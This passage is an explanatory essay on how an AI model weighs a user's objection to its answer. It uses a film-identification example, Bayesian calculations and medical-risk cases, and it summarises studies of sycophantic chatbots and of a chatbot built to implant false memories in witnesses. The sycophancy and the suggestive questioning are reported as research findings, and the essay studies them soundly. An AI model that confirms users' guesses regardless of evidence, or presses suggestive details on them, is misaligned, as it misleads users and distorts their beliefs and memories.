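2. Judge who was better placed to know. The answer may rest on a screenplay, several reviews or a vague association, and the user may have studied the film or slept through half of it. As before, the assistant shouldn't use its confidence in A to mark down the user's memory.
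3. Ask one question, if the answer could change the reply. "When did you last see the whole film?" is better than "Are you sure?", because people can be wrong about what they would remember. It is also better than "Could you have forgotten it?", which suggests an answer.
4. Re-examine the answer without assuming the user is right. The assistant should compare the friend's description with A and its rivals again before it writes "You're right". It can also consider whether it would change its answer if a stranger reported the same viewing and the same missing memory. If it wouldn't, it is probably giving way to the user and not to the evidence.
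5. Search, if it has a search tool. The assistant should search for a description of the scene without naming A, since a search for A will mostly return pages about A. It should disregard reviews that don't mention the scene, since Tran found that text without the answer can make models drop correct answers.
6. Keep, weaken, suspend or change the answer, and explain why. The assistant should weaken its answer if A is less probable but still the best candidate, change it if another film is now more probable, and suspend it if no film is probable enough to be worth naming. An explanation lets the user correct a mistaken assumption, such as which version they saw.

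The order of searching and asking the user can vary. OpenAI tells models to check the context and trusted sources first and to ask the user only if they are still uncertain, though they can also give a provisional answer and ask at the same time. Searching first makes sense for a film because a screenplay may make the question unnecessary, although no search will show how closely the user was watching.

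If the user still disagrees after the explanation, the assistant should normally stop pressing the point. OpenAI wants its models to make sure they and the user understand each other, without trying to persuade the user or becoming argumentative.

### Replies to three viewers

Suppose the assistant has no search tool and starts, as before, with credences of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The replies below contain no figures because OpenAI advises models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to give percentages only when someone asks for them.

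| The user | Credences after the objection | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Half-watched A on a flight six years ago and doesn't remember the scene | A 0.66, B 0.22 | "It's a short scene and you saw the film a long time ago, so you may have forgotten it. I still think A is the best match, but I can't look it up, so I'm not certain." |
| Watched all of A yesterday and doesn't remember the scene | A 0.20, B 0.54 | "You'd probably have noticed that scene if you watched the whole film yesterday, so I now doubt it's A. My next guess is B, though not a confident one. Was there anything similar in A, in case your friend described it loosely?" |
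| Says the scene is from B | A 0.20, B 0.77 | "B fits your friend's description too, and I think you're probably right. I'm relying on your memory here, so it's worth checking the scene before you tell your friend." |

The first viewer has a 0.2 chance of remembering a real scene (*r*), so the assistant keeps its answer with slightly less confidence. For the second viewer, *r* is 0.9, which makes B more likely than A. The question at the end of that reply allows that the viewer may have seen the scene but not recognised it from the description.

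The second reply would be wrong if the assistant had already found the scene in a screenplay. If its credence in A started at 0.99, a correction from a user who watched yesterday would lower it only to about 0.91. The assistant should then keep A, mention the screenplay, and ask whether the user watched a shortened version.

The third reply would be wrong if A were a remake of B and people often confused them, because A would still be the more likely film. The assistant could instead say that the two films are easy to mix up and ask about a detail that differs between them, such as where the scene takes place.

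### When a question or a search is worth its cost

A question takes the user's time, and sometimes the answer makes no difference. It is worth asking if

increase in the chance of a right answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user watched A casually, with an *r* of 0.2, or closely, with an *r* of 0.9, and thought both equally likely before the objection. Its credence in A is now 0.525, so if it names A without asking, it will be right 52.5 per cent of the time. If it asks how closely the user watched and the user answers accurately, it can name A to the casual viewer and B to the close one, and it will be right 62.5 per cent of the time.

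If a wrong title would leave the user looking through the wrong film for 20 minutes, the question saves them 2 minutes on average. It takes perhaps half a minute to answer, so it is worth asking. If they could spot a wrong title within 3 minutes, the question would save only 18 seconds, and the assistant should give its best guess.

Asking a question also won't improve the assistant's choice of film if the same film would be most probable whatever the user answered. For example, if the assistant had started with probabilities of 0.90 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.03 for C, A would still be the most probable film for either kind of viewer. Asking would only help the assistant decide how strongly to hedge.

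In the original example, even if a search settled the question only one time in four and otherwise changed nothing, it would raise the chance of a right answer by about 12 percentage points and save the user nearly two and a half minutes. The search would take only a few seconds, so the assistant should usually search first. The gain would be smaller if some results misled the assistant.

### When a mistake would be dangerous

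For medicines, allergies and legal deadlines, the most probable answer may not be a safe basis for action. Suppose a user uploads a medical letter recording a severe reaction to penicillin at age one. The assistant warns them about it, and they reply, "I don't remember ever reacting to penicillin." Hardly anyone remembers anything from that age, so *r* is close to zero and the reply should barely change the assistant's belief.

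Even good evidence against the allergy might not justify dropping the warning. Let *c* be the cost of avoiding penicillin unnecessarily and *L* the harm of taking it with the allergy. Avoiding it is better whenever the probability of an allergy is above

*c*/(*c* + *L*)

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, that threshold is about 0.1 per cent. A doctor's tests might lower the probability to that level, but a user's failure to remember could not.

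Caution can also be a reason to act on a user's correction, even when the assistant doubts it. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent confident that some tablets contain no penicillin, and the user says, "I had those once and came out in a rash. I'm sure there's penicillin in them." The assistant's belief about the ingredients may hardly change, since many things cause rashes. It should still suggest that the user speak to a pharmacist before taking another tablet, because a mistake about the ingredients could be serious and the user may have reacted to something else in them.

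A good reply is "I don't think they contain penicillin, but please check with a pharmacist before you take one, because a reaction could be serious." Replying "You're right, they contain penicillin" would be a mistake, because the user might pass that on to a doctor or wrongly avoid the tablets for years. OpenAI asks for more caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty when the stakes are high, and an assistant can be explicit about a 1 per cent doubt without exaggerating it.

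The same reasoning applies to a tenant who says, "I don't remember the letter giving a deadline," when the assistant thinks they have 14 days to reply. The tenant should treat the deadline as real until they find the letter, since replying early does little harm.

Sometimes neither choice is clearly safer. Stopping a heart medicine because of a half-remembered warning may be as dangerous as continuing to take it. In such cases, the assistant should help the user reach a doctor or pharmacist quickly, and shouldn't recommend stopping merely because the user objected.

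### Agreement that looks like confirmation

If the assistant drops A because the user doesn't remember the scene, the user may think that two sources now agree. Suppose the user started with even odds on whether the scene is in A. For an ordinary viewer with an *r* of 0.6, not remembering the scene should raise their credence that it isn't in A to about 0.70. The assistant then replies, "You're right, it isn't in A." If the user counts this as the word of a second, independent viewer, their credence rises to 0.85. But it should have stayed at 0.70, because an assistant that would have agreed either way has added no evidence. The friend may then hear that the user and an AI have both ruled out A, when the only evidence is that one person didn't remember the scene.

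Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this kind of mistake doesn't require wishful thinking. They imagine a perfectly Bayesian user who has some initial evidence *d*₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable it seems, and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with an example, *d*₁, chosen to fit that hypothesis. The user wrongly assumes that the example is a fair sample of the world and updates on it. Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might receive, the result for any hypothesis *h* is

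average of P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀)

So as a group, users are no closer to the truth after the conversation than before it. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit the hypothesis they happened to pick, and becomes more certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to find the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied the model's instructions for choosing those numbers.

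| How the model chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing numbers | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 had about the same effect without special instructions as when it had to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default model, although most still failed. In the confirming condition, the model gave only true examples of the rule, but its selection of examples misled people.

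Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task was abstract and that little depended on it. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1 per cent of people in the random condition giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the model confirmed. The participants also had a guess to test, whereas a user who only reports a missing memory may have none. The experiment is more relevant to the user who names film B, because an assistant that lists only the ways B fits the description would be confirming a guess in much the same way. The assistant should also mention what doesn't fit, and compare film A with the same description.

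Users may not notice the problem. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use those chatbots again. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts, people who received sycophantic advice became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic models as less biased. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore mistake harmful replies for good service.

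The simplest remedy is for the assistant to say what its agreement is based on. If it says "I'm relying on your memory here," the user knows not to treat its agreement as further evidence, as they could if it had said "I found the scene in the screenplay of B."

### Insistence that changes what the user remembers

An assistant that wrongly insists on A can also do damage, because people may come to remember things a chatbot has suggested. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the questions were misleading. Some people answered in a survey, some to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers.

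People who used the language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The chatbot misled them in 36.4 per cent of their responses to the misleading questions. A week later, they still had about as many false memories and were more confident in them than the control group was in its false memories.

The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead people by asking about things that hadn't happened and then affirming the answers of those who went along. Ordinary assistants don't set out to do this, and the experiment didn't test whether someone who has already denied remembering something can be persuaded that they remember it. But if an assistant vividly describes a scene and wrongly insists that it is in A, it supplies a false detail, and it may well congratulate the user on remembering if they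 waver.

The assistant should ask what the user remembers from that part of A before it adds any details to the friend's description. If it first describes a red coat and a broken lift, and the user then says "Oh yes, the red coat", the assistant can't tell whether they are remembering the film or the description. The assistant should also avoid telling users that they must have forgotten the scene. It could instead say "It's easy to forget a short scene", which leaves open the possibility that the scene was never there.

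### Teaching models to update

Developers could write the six steps into a model's instructions, but the model could still misjudge how far to change its confidence. They could also train models on examples of good updating. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha, Allen and colleagues tested this with simulated customers choosing flights. Each customer had hidden preferences, such as for price and number of stops. In each of several rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred.

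An ideal assistant would assign a probability to every possible set of preferences and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice. Ordinary language models fell well short of this, and many hardly improved after the first round. The researchers wrote a program that did the calculation exactly, then trained language models to imitate its recommendations. The trained models made much better recommendations. They also improved at recommending hotels and products from a shopping site, although their training had covered only flights.

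The Bayesian program's early recommendations were often wrong because it had seen too few of the customer's choices. Models trained to imitate it still did better than models trained on recommendations that were always right. Its recommendations showed what was reasonable to guess at the time, rather than which flight the customer actually wanted. Training for disputes with users should likewise teach reasonable guesses. An assistant should learn to keep A as its answer when a casual viewer doesn't remember the scene, even in training examples where the scene turns out not to be in A.

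A developer could apply the method to missing memories by simulating viewers who differ in how recently and how closely they watched. A program would calculate the right credence after each objection, and the model would learn to match it. But the researchers could calculate the ideal flight recommendation only because they had created the customers and knew all their possible preferences. Nobody knows *r* for most real viewers and scenes, and a model trained on badly chosen values would consistently make the wrong adjustment. When Atwell and colleagues tried to train a small model toward Bayesian consistency, the training also made it defer more to strangers, so developers would need to test whether their model had learned to weigh memories or only to defer more.
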